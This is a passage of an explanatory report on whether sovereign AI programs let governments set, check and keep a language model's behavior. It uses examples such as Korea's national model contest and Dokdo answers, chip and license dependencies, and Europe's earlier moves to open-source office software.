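# Do National Sovereign AI Programs Give Governments Control over Model Behavior?

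## What sovereign AI programs are and what controlling a model means

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to bring artificial intelligence under national control. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as a policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. The idea grew out of digital sovereignty, the older view that states should direct the digital technology that shapes their politics, economy and defense. A sovereign AI program is any government-backed effort to build, adapt or host AI under domestic control. Some programs buy supercomputers, while others produce a national model. This is a language model that its makers develop or adapt at home and present as the country's alternative to foreign ones. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some national models come from private firms without state money.

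Chavez found that the aim governments state most often is protecting national languages from models trained mainly on English. They also want to protect their culture, build a domestic industry, and guard against losing access to foreign models, a worry that became concrete when two American models were withdrawn in June 2026. Taiwan encountered the cultural problem in 2023, when its national academy released a trial model for traditional Chinese text. When users asked about National Day, the model gave October 1, which is China's National Day. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of models to make things up; Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse. The same year, Taiwan's government launched TAIDE, a separate $7.4 million project that adapted models from the American company Meta with Taiwanese government and media text.

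### The case for owning a model

The best-known advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. In February 2024, he told a summit of governments in Dubai that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog). Of building AI infrastructure, he added, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people" (Taipei Times, 2024). NVIDIA dominates the market for high-end AI chips and gains from every such program. That does not make his argument wrong, but the word "codifies" assumes that the culture a country puts into a model determines how the model behaves. By January 2026, Huang was proposing a less expensive approach. He said in a conversation at Davos, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, that a country could always import AI, but that open models combined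 with local expertise should let it make its own.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had led or helped lead national models in Singapore and Switzerland, made the argument more carefully in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. They reasoned that a language model frames issues for citizens and influences which conclusions seem reasonable, so a government that relies on another party's model may give up control over how the model handles history or national identity. They argued that a government that owns the model can keep its values in line with national norms and set its own rules for political neutrality. As an example, they cited the restrictions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, placed on political content during the 2024 US election. The example shows a supplier making political choices on its customers' behalf, but Lu and colleagues did not test their claim that an owner's choices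 take effect in a model.

They do not want every country to build everything, and expect national models to be used alongside commercial ones. Other analysts go further and treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, compared five countries and described "partial sovereignty". India, for instance, develops its own language models but depends on American chips and cloud services. On this view, the useful choice for a country is which dependencies to accept, and on whom. The term "sovereign AI" is also unsettled. By August 2026, NVIDIA had retitled its account of the Dubai speech "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country".

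Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, gave the idea of degree a mathematical form. Their sovereignty index is a weighted sum,

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where D is control of data, C of computing power, M of models, and N is "normative alignment", the embedding of local languages, values and priorities. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights express a government's priorities. Spending raises each term with diminishing returns; for alignment, N = 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is the money spent on it and a is how well the country turns money into results. Control of models also gets a bonus when data and computing power are both strong. A government then chooses how open to be to foreign technology, stopping where the added risk of exposure outweighs the added benefit.

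The formula for N does not include M, so a country could in principle buy full alignment with its own values without controlling any model. Huang's "codifies" and the ownership argument of Lu and colleagues suggest instead that alignment and control are linked. Judging which view is closer to the truth requires knowing where a model's behavior comes from.

### How a model gets its behavior

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models. Whoever selects the pretraining text decides what material about a given border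 or war the model is trained on. The resulting pretrained-only model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Fine-tuning turns the model into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Much of a model's tone, political caution and safety comes from this stage, including how reliably it refuses harmful requests and avoids harmful conduct nobody asked for. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again, and doing so can be inexpensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, the adapted model uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8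 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The add-on can be stored in a separate file, which the holder of the weights can attach or remove.

After training, an operator can still change a model's answers without changing its weights by placing a hidden text, the system message, ahead of every user's question. In one experiment from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 gave Russia as the owner of Crimea when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. When researchers told the model to act as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. The model's supplier sets the limits on these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, sets out a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's own rules above an operator's instructions, and the operator's above the user's.

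Operators can also supply documents for the model to draw on, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave models ten Wikipedia passages per question and scored how often the answers agreed across the claimants' languages. When the passages were only in the language of the question, agreement fell from 78.6 to 71.7 out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 64.2 to 74.3 for Command-R, which its developer had trained for this kind of use. Supplied documents can therefore change a model's answers, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model.

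Filters, the outermost layer, are separate programs that screen a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Developers combine them with safeguards in training and with later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this strategy defense-in-depth. Whoever runs the service also runs the filters. They are not part of the model's weights, so a government that downloads a model has to supply its own.

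### Four routes open to a government

The quickest route is to use a model hosted by a foreign supplier. The government accesses the model over a network on the supplier's terms, and the supplier keeps the weights.

A foreign supplier may also localize its model or let it run on machines in the country. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum but is still based on the global model. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported similar work by OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 on local dialect, culture and law. Other suppliers sell a dedicated copy of their model in a government-approved cloud. This keeps data there and, as Lu and colleagues point out, keeps the version from changing unexpectedly.

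The government can instead fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The downloaded model is then the base model of the national one. Lu and colleagues warn that most models marketed as "open-source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold some of the training data or the training recipe.

In the last route, the program pretrains its own model from scratch, which takes far more chip time than adapting an existing one. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million hours of chip time. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of the same size in about 76,000 hours.

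| Route | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Instructions and documents | Filters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model | Supplier | Supplier | Government, within the supplier's rules | Supplier; government can add more | Supplier |
| Localized or locally hosted foreign model | Supplier | Mostly supplier | Divided by contract | Divided by contract | Supplier, or a licensed local copy |
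| Fine-tune of foreign open weights | Foreign developer | Foreign developer, then program | Program | Program | Program |
| Built from scratch | Program | Program | Program | Program | Program |

### Setting, checking and keeping a behavior

The table shows how many levers a government holds, but not whether they work. Judging that requires a stricter definition of "control". A government controls a model's behavior to the extent that it can set the behavior (choose it and get the model to produce it), check it (verify that the model has it) and keep it (stop others from changing or removing it).

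Checking a model's behavior is hard because one answer in one language proves little. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on twenty matched statements about the Russia–Ukraine war in 112 languages. Ranking countries by the answers given in their languages produced much the same order for all three models, so switching from one American supplier to another would not have removed the pattern. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), since extended to models from 2026, includes scores on China's claims in the South China Sea. Switching from English to Chinese moved every model's average score in the same direction, but by 1.62 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and only 0.18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is also Chinese. A ministry that tested Qwen in only one of these languages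 would have learned rather little about its answers in the other.

To keep the behavior it wants, a government has to guard against both the model's supplier and its users. A supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model, and Lu and colleagues note that the big commercial providers replace versions within months to roughly a year. Users can retrain weights they have downloaded or use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give help it is trained to refuse. Singh and Sengupta add that repeated updates and training on user feedback can gradually move a model away from what was originally intended, so they treat sovereignty as continuing work.

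### One border, four routes

Dokdo, which Japan calls Takeshima, is a group of islets that South Korea controls and both countries claim. The South Korean government's position is that no dispute exists. Suppose it runs a public chatbot and wants the chatbot to give that position to anyone who asks. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* reports that the country's science ministry was planning something similar, a "Korean-style ChatGPT", in mid-2026.

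A foreign hosted model's default answer can contradict Seoul's position on Dokdo. The Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reported that in January 2024 ChatGPT described Dokdo as an internationally disputed territory in Korean, English and Japanese, and that the Korean professor Seo Kyung-duk sent OpenAI a protest. A ministry could write Seoul's position into the system message, which would probably change most answers. But it could test the result only by asking the model questions, and it would have to test again whenever the supplier changed the model.

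With a localized ChatGPT, the ministry would be asking OpenAI to set the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. An instruction to deny that a dispute exists seems hard to reconcile with that commitment. A licensed copy on Korean machines would be easier to keep stable, but the license would determine what the ministry could change.

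There is some evidence on fine-tunes of foreign weights, though it comes from small models that are now old. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested models with questions about Dokdo, islets claimed by both Korea and Japan, in four languages and four formats. Bllossom, a Korean adaptation of Llama 3, gave answers that favored Korea's claim in 12 of 16 cases and Japan's in one, a true-or-false question in Japanese. The other three answers, including the one to the open question in Korean, were neutral or unusable. National training may explain less of this than it seems to, because Qwen1.5, from China, which has no claim to the islets, favored Korea in 9 of 16 answers. Answers from Rakuten's Japanese model were split between the two claims. These leanings were incidental effects of local training data. A program that trained on the exact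 answer it wanted could presumably get that answer more consistently, and since it would hold the weights, no supplier could alter its copy.

A model built from scratch has no foreign developer, but it can still draw on foreign text. Naver, South Korea's largest portal, trains its own language models. In October 2025 its AI search summary listed Dokdo as Japanese territory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*. The system had taken this from Japanese foreign ministry material it retrieved in response to a search for "Japanese territory". An internet user noticed, and Naver corrected the summary as soon as it heard, without needing a foreign company's permission.

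## What governments have built, and on whose models and chips

Most sovereign AI programs buy computing power, and only about a third produce a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, tracks these programs in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the index had 184 projects outside the United States and China by June 2026. Of these, 59% were infrastructure such as data centers and chip clusters, 32% were models and 9% were datasets. The index includes a project if a government puts substantial public money into it and explicitly ties it to national strategic interests, so it leaves out models that private firms develop without state support.

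The projects come from 67 countries, but 40% of those countries had only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Investment is even more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. These totals combine announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they reflect governments' ambitions better than what has been built.

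### Whose models

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), by Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index, gives the most detailed breakdown of the models. It analyzes an earlier version of the index, with data to January 2026, that listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects were language-model efforts, and 40 of those disclosed their method: 17 built models from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight base and 4 did both. So 23 projects relied at least partly on another developer's model. Several used more than one, which gives 36 uses in all.

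| Base model family | Developer | Uses | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (US) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper | OpenAI (US) | 3 | 8% |
| Not named | – | 1 | 3% |

The three American families account for 23 of the 36 uses, or 64%. Without Whisper, which transcribes speech and has little to do with a chatbot's opinions, the American share is 20 of 33, or 61%.

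By June 2026, 25 projects had disclosed their base model, and 14 of them (56%) used Llama. The table's figure for Llama is 39% because it counts uses instead of projects. The index page lists 21 of about 63 model projects as built from scratch, or a third, while the CNAS article puts the share at about 40%. The four mixed projects may explain the difference, since including them would give 25 of 63, or 40%. Both sources report that the number has grown quickly, and CNAS attributes the growth to governments' fear of losing access to foreign suppliers.

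These models are well behind the best ones. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Some are still good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models did.

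Taiwan's TAIDE team used local data to adapt two American models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, at the country's national supercomputing center. Chavez's 2024 survey for Lawfare lists the center's chips as NVIDIA H100s, an American design. Chile's Latam-GPT also starts from Llama.

Singapore's SEA-LION has used both Llama and Qwen, and was the only project in the index built on Qwen before 2025. The most prominent Qwen adaptation is K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning that the Abu Dhabi company G42 and a local AI university released in September 2025. They built it on Qwen 2.5, months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a data center project with OpenAI. A country can evidently depend on China for a model and on the United States for computing at the same time.

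Chavez counted four new Qwen-based projects in 2025, one in each quarter: two in Thailand, one in the UAE and one in Uganda. By mid-2026, Egypt also had one. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, by contrast, had direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base model, so the weights Kazakhstan relies on may not be public.

None of this shows how the models behave. The CNAS entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists the number of layers, vocabulary size, chips, license and sponsors, but not what the model answers about a disputed border or which harmful requests it refuses. A rival inventory, Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report*, has the same gap. It scores models on 19 variables grouped under build, ownership, language and application. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is near the top of that ranking, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon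 H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, although Chavez lists it among the models built on Llama. Without tests of ALLaM's answers, neither the ranking nor the Llama listing shows whether the Saudi government can control what the model says.

### South Korea's argument over "from scratch"

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry started a competition to develop a national AI model and tried to define in its rules how much of the model must be domestic. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry wanted developers to do everything from design to pretraining themselves and ruled out fine-tunes of foreign models, however well they performed.

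The rule soon ran into a hard case. Naver Cloud, from the same group as the search engine that had listed Dokdo as Japanese, entered a model that could process images as well as text. In early January 2026, critics compared its weights with those of Alibaba's Qwen and found a close match in the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. One of their measures was cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b, it is

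cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The value is 1 when the two lists are proportional. It should be close to 0 for large encoders that different teams trained from random starting weights, so a high value suggests a common origin. Naver Cloud acknowledged that it had used Qwen's encoder. It told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder was "a kind of tool" and that the company could switch to its own later (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

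On January 15 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and another team, NC AI, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that Naver Cloud had passed the performance tests and failed only on originality. At a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, the ministry objected that Naver had left the outside weights frozen, using them without further training. It accepted open-source components and called outside encoders common practice, but said teams had to do the training themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience".

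Two other entrants, Upstage and SK Telecom, had also faced criticism. Both passed because the experts found no technical defect, only a failure to credit outside work properly. For later rounds, the ministry planned to replace the yes-or-no test with a score for how much of the training each team had done. Naver declined to reapply. By June it had made its own encoder, described in NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

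The ruling concerned who had trained the model and barely addressed how the model behaves. Typed questions do not pass through a vision encoder, so the Chinese vision encoder would not have directly affected what Naver's model wrote in answer to a typed question about Dokdo. It could have affected how the model interpreted a photograph or a map. The rule makes sense as industrial policy, because a team that trains its own components learns how to do it again, but it is weak evidence of control over a model's values.

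The rule also applied to weights, not chips. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights, passed even though the company pretrained it on American-designed chips. Pretraining covered about 10 trillion tokens and used between 1,024 and 1,536 NVIDIA H200s for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours.

In August 2026 the ministry dropped the startup Motif Technologies from the competition despite its strong results on international benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Three teams remained, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The project originally aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government has since acknowledged that rapid advances abroad changed the situation, and it has planned a second program for frontier models, the most capable of their time (Lee, 2026, *Korea's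 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

Korea's frontier program, which is meant to produce a more capable Korean model, will get 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and is due to start in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won, or 83% of the budget, would go to 10,000 chips from NVIDIA, an American company, and 800 billion won to training data.

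Even if the ministry could set every answer its national model gives, most South Koreans who use AI apps would still get answers from OpenAI's models. Ahn (2026), in the Korean-language article *The Last Golden Time to Catch Up with the AI Leaders*, reported figures from a speech by the ministry's head of AI policy and from a market tracker. In October 2026, about 91% of South Koreans who used AI apps used ChatGPT. On a widely used index of model performance, the best Korean model scored 47, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one.

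### What stays foreign after a download

A government that has downloaded a model's weights can run that version as long as it has suitable machines. Most of those machines contain American technology. NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

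CNAS found that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between its April and August versions. This could reflect growing independence, or newer projects may have published less about their suppliers. The entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, lists only Spanish and EU partners but gives the chips as "not specified".

Few alternatives to NVIDIA's chips are available at the necessary scale. AMD and Intel are American too. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Dependence on chips differs from dependence on a hosted model, because a supplier that stops selling chips does not usually disable the ones already installed. The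 government is affected when it wants to expand or replace its machines.

A government that rents its machines also depends on the company that operates them. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle provides and operates the cloud service. Keeping the data in the country does not by itself exempt a foreign operator from its home government's laws.

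The United States and China control about 90% of the computing used for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper cites CNAS, which took the figure from Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China.

That estimate has three weaknesses. The data covered only 10–20% of existing capacity, although Epoch AI considered the distribution broadly representative, and Epoch has since retired the dataset. The figure is also a year and a half old. Finally, it measures where machines are located, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski write about control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many clusters are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them. American companies could therefore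 control more than the share located in the United States, or foreign customers could be using a good part of that share. Computing power is very concentrated, but the often-repeated 90% figure is a rough estimate.

### The rising cost of keeping up

Woodward and Rogoyski also use Epoch AI's figures, which show that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016, and 3.5 each year since 2020. They cite Ben Cottier and colleagues' *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), which projects that single runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Chips make up roughly half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff most of the rest.

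Better training methods, however, halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer can match an old model with an eighth of the computing power, even without better chips. Over the same two years, the cost of a frontier training run would rise about twelvefold at the faster rate. A government with a steady budget can therefore build a better model every year and still fall further behind the leaders.

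This is close to decisive for Woodward and Rogoyski, who write about cyber defense, because attackers may have newer models than defenders. It matters less for a government that mainly wants a chatbot to handle national history in a certain way, which doesn't require the best model. But people have to be willing to use the chatbot, and judging by the Korean figures, their reluctance appears to be a serious obstacle.

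### Licenses and the next version

Adapting an open-weight model avoids most of these costs, but the developer's license may limit what others can do with the model. Of the 50 model projects in Chavez's count, 26 release their weights on permissive terms, 11 attach restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and 6 have promised a release. Three are clearly closed, and the status of the other four is unclear. Programs that adapt an existing model generally pass on that model's license, so a foreign company may have written some of the conditions on a government's national model. In the Korean dispute, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* raised the question of what would happen if a license were revoked.

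Publication has a cost for control as well, because a government that releases its weights can keep only its own copy unchanged.

The bigger uncertainty is whether developers will release the next version. Programs keep the weights they have downloaded, but those weights become outdated, and a program that wants a better base model needs someone to release one. In his May 2026 essay, Chavez saw signs that the supply was tightening. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after safety reviews that covered biological, chemical and cyber risks. Alibaba was also signaling a more closed approach to Qwen. Meta and Alibaba supplied 19 of the 36 base-model uses in the January data, so policy changes at these two companies could affect about half of the market.

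Other suppliers have since released open-weight models that are too recent to appear in the CNAS data. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* describes as a pitch for an American alternative to Chinese models.

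NVIDIA also supplies a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. It leads the Nemotron Coalition, in which companies share research, data and computing power to develop open models. The founding members include Sarvam, which the Indian government chose to build a national model, and Mistral. Naver joined in June 2026 (NAVER Cloud, 2026), five months after it lost its place in the Korean competition because of a Chinese component. If governments lose Llama as an option, Nemotron would partly make up for it. With Nemotron, one company could supply both a government's chips and its base model.

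### Sovereignty as a product

NVIDIA is one of many companies that now sell AI sovereignty products to governments. In July 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reviewed the main products of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, along with a selection from smaller firms. Their paper, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), concludes that the large companies' products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

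NVIDIA's main offer is the "AI factory", a ready-made data center often run by a national telecom company. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries. A buyer gains machines on its own soil and local control over its data. But leaving NVIDIA becomes harder, because moving to AMD or Intel chips would mean rewriting a lot of code. The buyer also remains exposed to American export rules, which delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

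OpenAI's program, OpenAI for Countries, had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. Through it, OpenAI localizes its models and helps finance data centers that can run them. Customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models, so they still depend on OpenAI to keep any behavior they want. OpenAI can also halt infrastructure projects on its own initiative, as it did when it shelved its Stargate project in the UK.

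Every smaller local company that Meinhardt and colleagues looked at also had notable foreign dependencies, such as NVIDIA's chip designs, factories in Taiwan, Microsoft's cloud or another developer's language model. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, offers data centers and models for the Australian market but relies on NVIDIA chips. These firms seemed to use "sovereign" to mean that the system runs in the country and under its law, wherever the parts come from.

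The review was selective and relied mostly on official announcements, so it is better evidence of what companies offer than of what their contracts allow. Stanford HAI has received money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and one author of the brief consults for Google. The funding is not an obvious reason to doubt the brief's conclusions, since they are unflattering to those companies.

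### The case for several suppliers

A program that still depends on foreign suppliers has not necessarily failed. Like CSET, Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, and Meinhardt and colleagues interpret the market as "strategic diversification". On this view, a government that can choose among Llama, Qwen and Mistral is in a better position than one that can only use ChatGPT, even though all its options are foreign. It can switch if one supplier threatens to withdraw, so the threat matters less.

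A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that each model supplier has a chance p of cutting off a country in a given year, independently of the others, and that there is a chance c of an event that stops all of them at once. With n interchangeable suppliers, the chance of losing access altogether is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − pⁿ).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10% and c is 5%. The risk is then 14.5% with one supplier and about 6% with two. Further suppliers hardly help, because the common cause alone keeps the risk from falling below 5%. The inventories describe a similar structure. Base models are fairly good substitutes for one another, and SEA-LION has already used more than one. It is harder to find a substitute for the chips, since almost every program that might switch from Llama to Qwen would run both on NVIDIA hardware.

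A single political decision could also restrict access to several kinds of model at once. Woodward and Rogoyski note reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. If Washington extended such limits to its allies, it could restrict their access to both American hosted models and the main alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping copies of lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site. This protects access to the current version but doesn't secure access to better ones.

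Diversification is thus a reasonable answer to the fear of being cut off, but it does less for a government worried about values. A new base model has different training data and default behavior, so a program that switches has to repeat its fine-tuning and test again whether the model gives the intended answers.

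## Europe's record of moving public offices to open-source software

Since the early 2000s, European public authorities have been trying to stop depending on Microsoft, a dominant American software supplier, usually by replacing its products with open-source software. The license for such software lets anyone read, run, change and share its source code, the instructions that programmers write. A government that downloads a language model's weights similarly hopes to stop depending on the company that made the model.

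### Munich's return to Windows

In 2003 the city of Munich decided to move its office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, an open-source operating system. According to the European Commission's *LiMux IT evolution*, the city started with about 14,000 computers, 16,000 users and 300 software products. Munich's reasons were partly economic, but it also wanted better security and independence from software companies. Under the project, called LiMux, the city got its own version of Linux and later adopted LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office.

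In *Late Lessons Learned LiMux*, Jähne (2024), who managed LiMux's software releases, writes that the work really began in 2006 and was successfully completed in 2013, by which time it covered about 15,000 PCs. Jähne puts the project team at about 40 people, in a city with roughly 1,000 IT workers, more than 50 sites and more than 20 separate organizations.

LiMux had cost €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading to newer versions of Windows and Office, according to a case study on the website of Ubuntu, the version of Linux that Munich adapted. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had an obvious interest in that comparison.

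In 2014, Munich's new leadership, a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and conservatives (CSU) under Mayor Dieter Reiter, began to favor Windows. The council still reiterated its support for open source in 2015, according to the European Commission. But on November 23, 2017, the coalition outvoted the Greens and other opposition parties and chose to put Windows 10 on 29,000 computers. Silicon UK's *Munich approves €49.3m Windows 10 migration* puts the cost at €49.3 million, or about €1,700 per computer. LiMux had cost about €1,640 for each of its 14,000 PCs. The two budgets cover different work, but they do not suggest that Linux was more expensive.

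Supporters of the return gave other reasons. In The Register's *Munich council* (2017), SPD councillor Anne Hübner said that the city had spent a lot of money on workarounds to become independent of Microsoft and that "those efforts eventually failed". Kristina Frank of the CSU complained that communicating with other authorities was very difficult, and that having to develop everything itself had left Munich's IT 10 to 15 years behind the market. CIO Dive also reports incompatibilities between the city's two operating systems and a wish for simpler management. Many employees were also unhappy with the software.

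Opponents of Munich's decision to drop Linux saw it as political. It's FOSS's *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*, an advocate's account, notes that Microsoft had moved its German headquarters to Munich the year before. It repeats a rumor that the headquarters move was part of a deal, but says its author could not confirm this. It also criticizes a study by the computer maker HP that Microsoft paid for and never published. Other critics blamed inefficiency rather than Linux.

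Neither account is complete. The technical problems were real, but some arose because the migration had covered only part of the city. About 40% of Munich's users had Windows machines in 2017, so its IT staff had to maintain two systems, which was as much a reason to finish the migration as to reverse it. The change in political leadership best explains why the council chose to reverse it, though a council that still wanted Linux might also have failed to fix the problems. A later coalition of Greens and Social Democrats moved the city back toward open source.

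### The French Gendarmerie

France's Gendarmerie nationale, a police force with military status, moved to open-source software more slowly and never switched back. In 2001 a team of its own IT experts, led by the technical architect Pascal Danek, began the work that led to its adoption of Linux, according to a European Commission case study (2012). The force wanted systems that did not depend on third parties. It started moving its computers to Ubuntu in 2008.

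The French Gendarmerie replaced its office software before its operating system. Linux Magazine's *French Gendarmes Rely on Ubuntu* reported that the force needed 12,000 to 15,000 office-software licenses a year until 2004. A forum post, *France quietly deployed 100,000+ Linux machines in their police force*, dates the switch to OpenOffice, the forerunner of LibreOffice, to 2005. If that date is right, officers had about three years to get used to the new programs before the force replaced Windows.

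The French Gendarmerie's move to Linux was much larger than Munich's. *Linux on desktop* (Dumond, 2013) lists 95,000 users and about 85,000 computers on 4,300 local networks, in mainland France and overseas. The force planned to move 10,000 computers a year. Jean-Pascal Chateau, one of its officers, told Ubuntu that the problems with Microsoft had been financial, not technical, and that Windows would cost €2 million a year more. That is about €24 a year for each of the 85,000 computers. His colleague Lieutenant-Colonel Xavier Guimard claimed a much larger saving. He said the year's IT budget would fall by 70%, mostly because the force would buy fewer proprietary licenses.

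These accounts come mainly from people who ran the migration or supplied the software, so they may leave out complaints from officers. The system's longevity is harder to dismiss. In April 2026 the Gendarmerie was still running GendBuntu, its adapted version of Ubuntu, on more than 100,000 machines, according to Tech Newsday's *France orders full shift from Windows to Linux across government workstations*.

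In-house skill and a gradual timetable probably helped. The chain of command probably did too, because a police force can keep to a plan for two decades without asking a city council to renew it.

### Schleswig-Holstein since 2024

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has moved faster and left a much fuller record of what went wrong. A Green minister proposed the idea in 2020, and Dirk Schrödter, a conservative, has since adopted it as his own project. In April 2024 the cabinet made LibreOffice the standard for about 30,000 workplaces. *Der offene Norden* (Tonekaboni and Wölbert, 2025) describes a plan that also covers email, file sharing, user accounts, telephones and eventually Windows. The state's Microsoft Office licenses ran out in October 2025, which gave the plan a hard deadline.

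Email caused the worst trouble. In April 2025 Dataport, an IT provider that several German states own jointly, began moving mailboxes to Open-Xchange, a German open-source system. The system slowed in late summer, and the government acknowledged that the delays were at times unacceptable. Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter from Schrödter to parliament, attributed the delays to the way Dataport and Open-Xchange had divided up the database. The database, as divided, could not handle the millions of old calendar entries that the state had chosen to transfer, and searches for free meeting times added to the delays. Engineers rearranged the database over several evenings in September.

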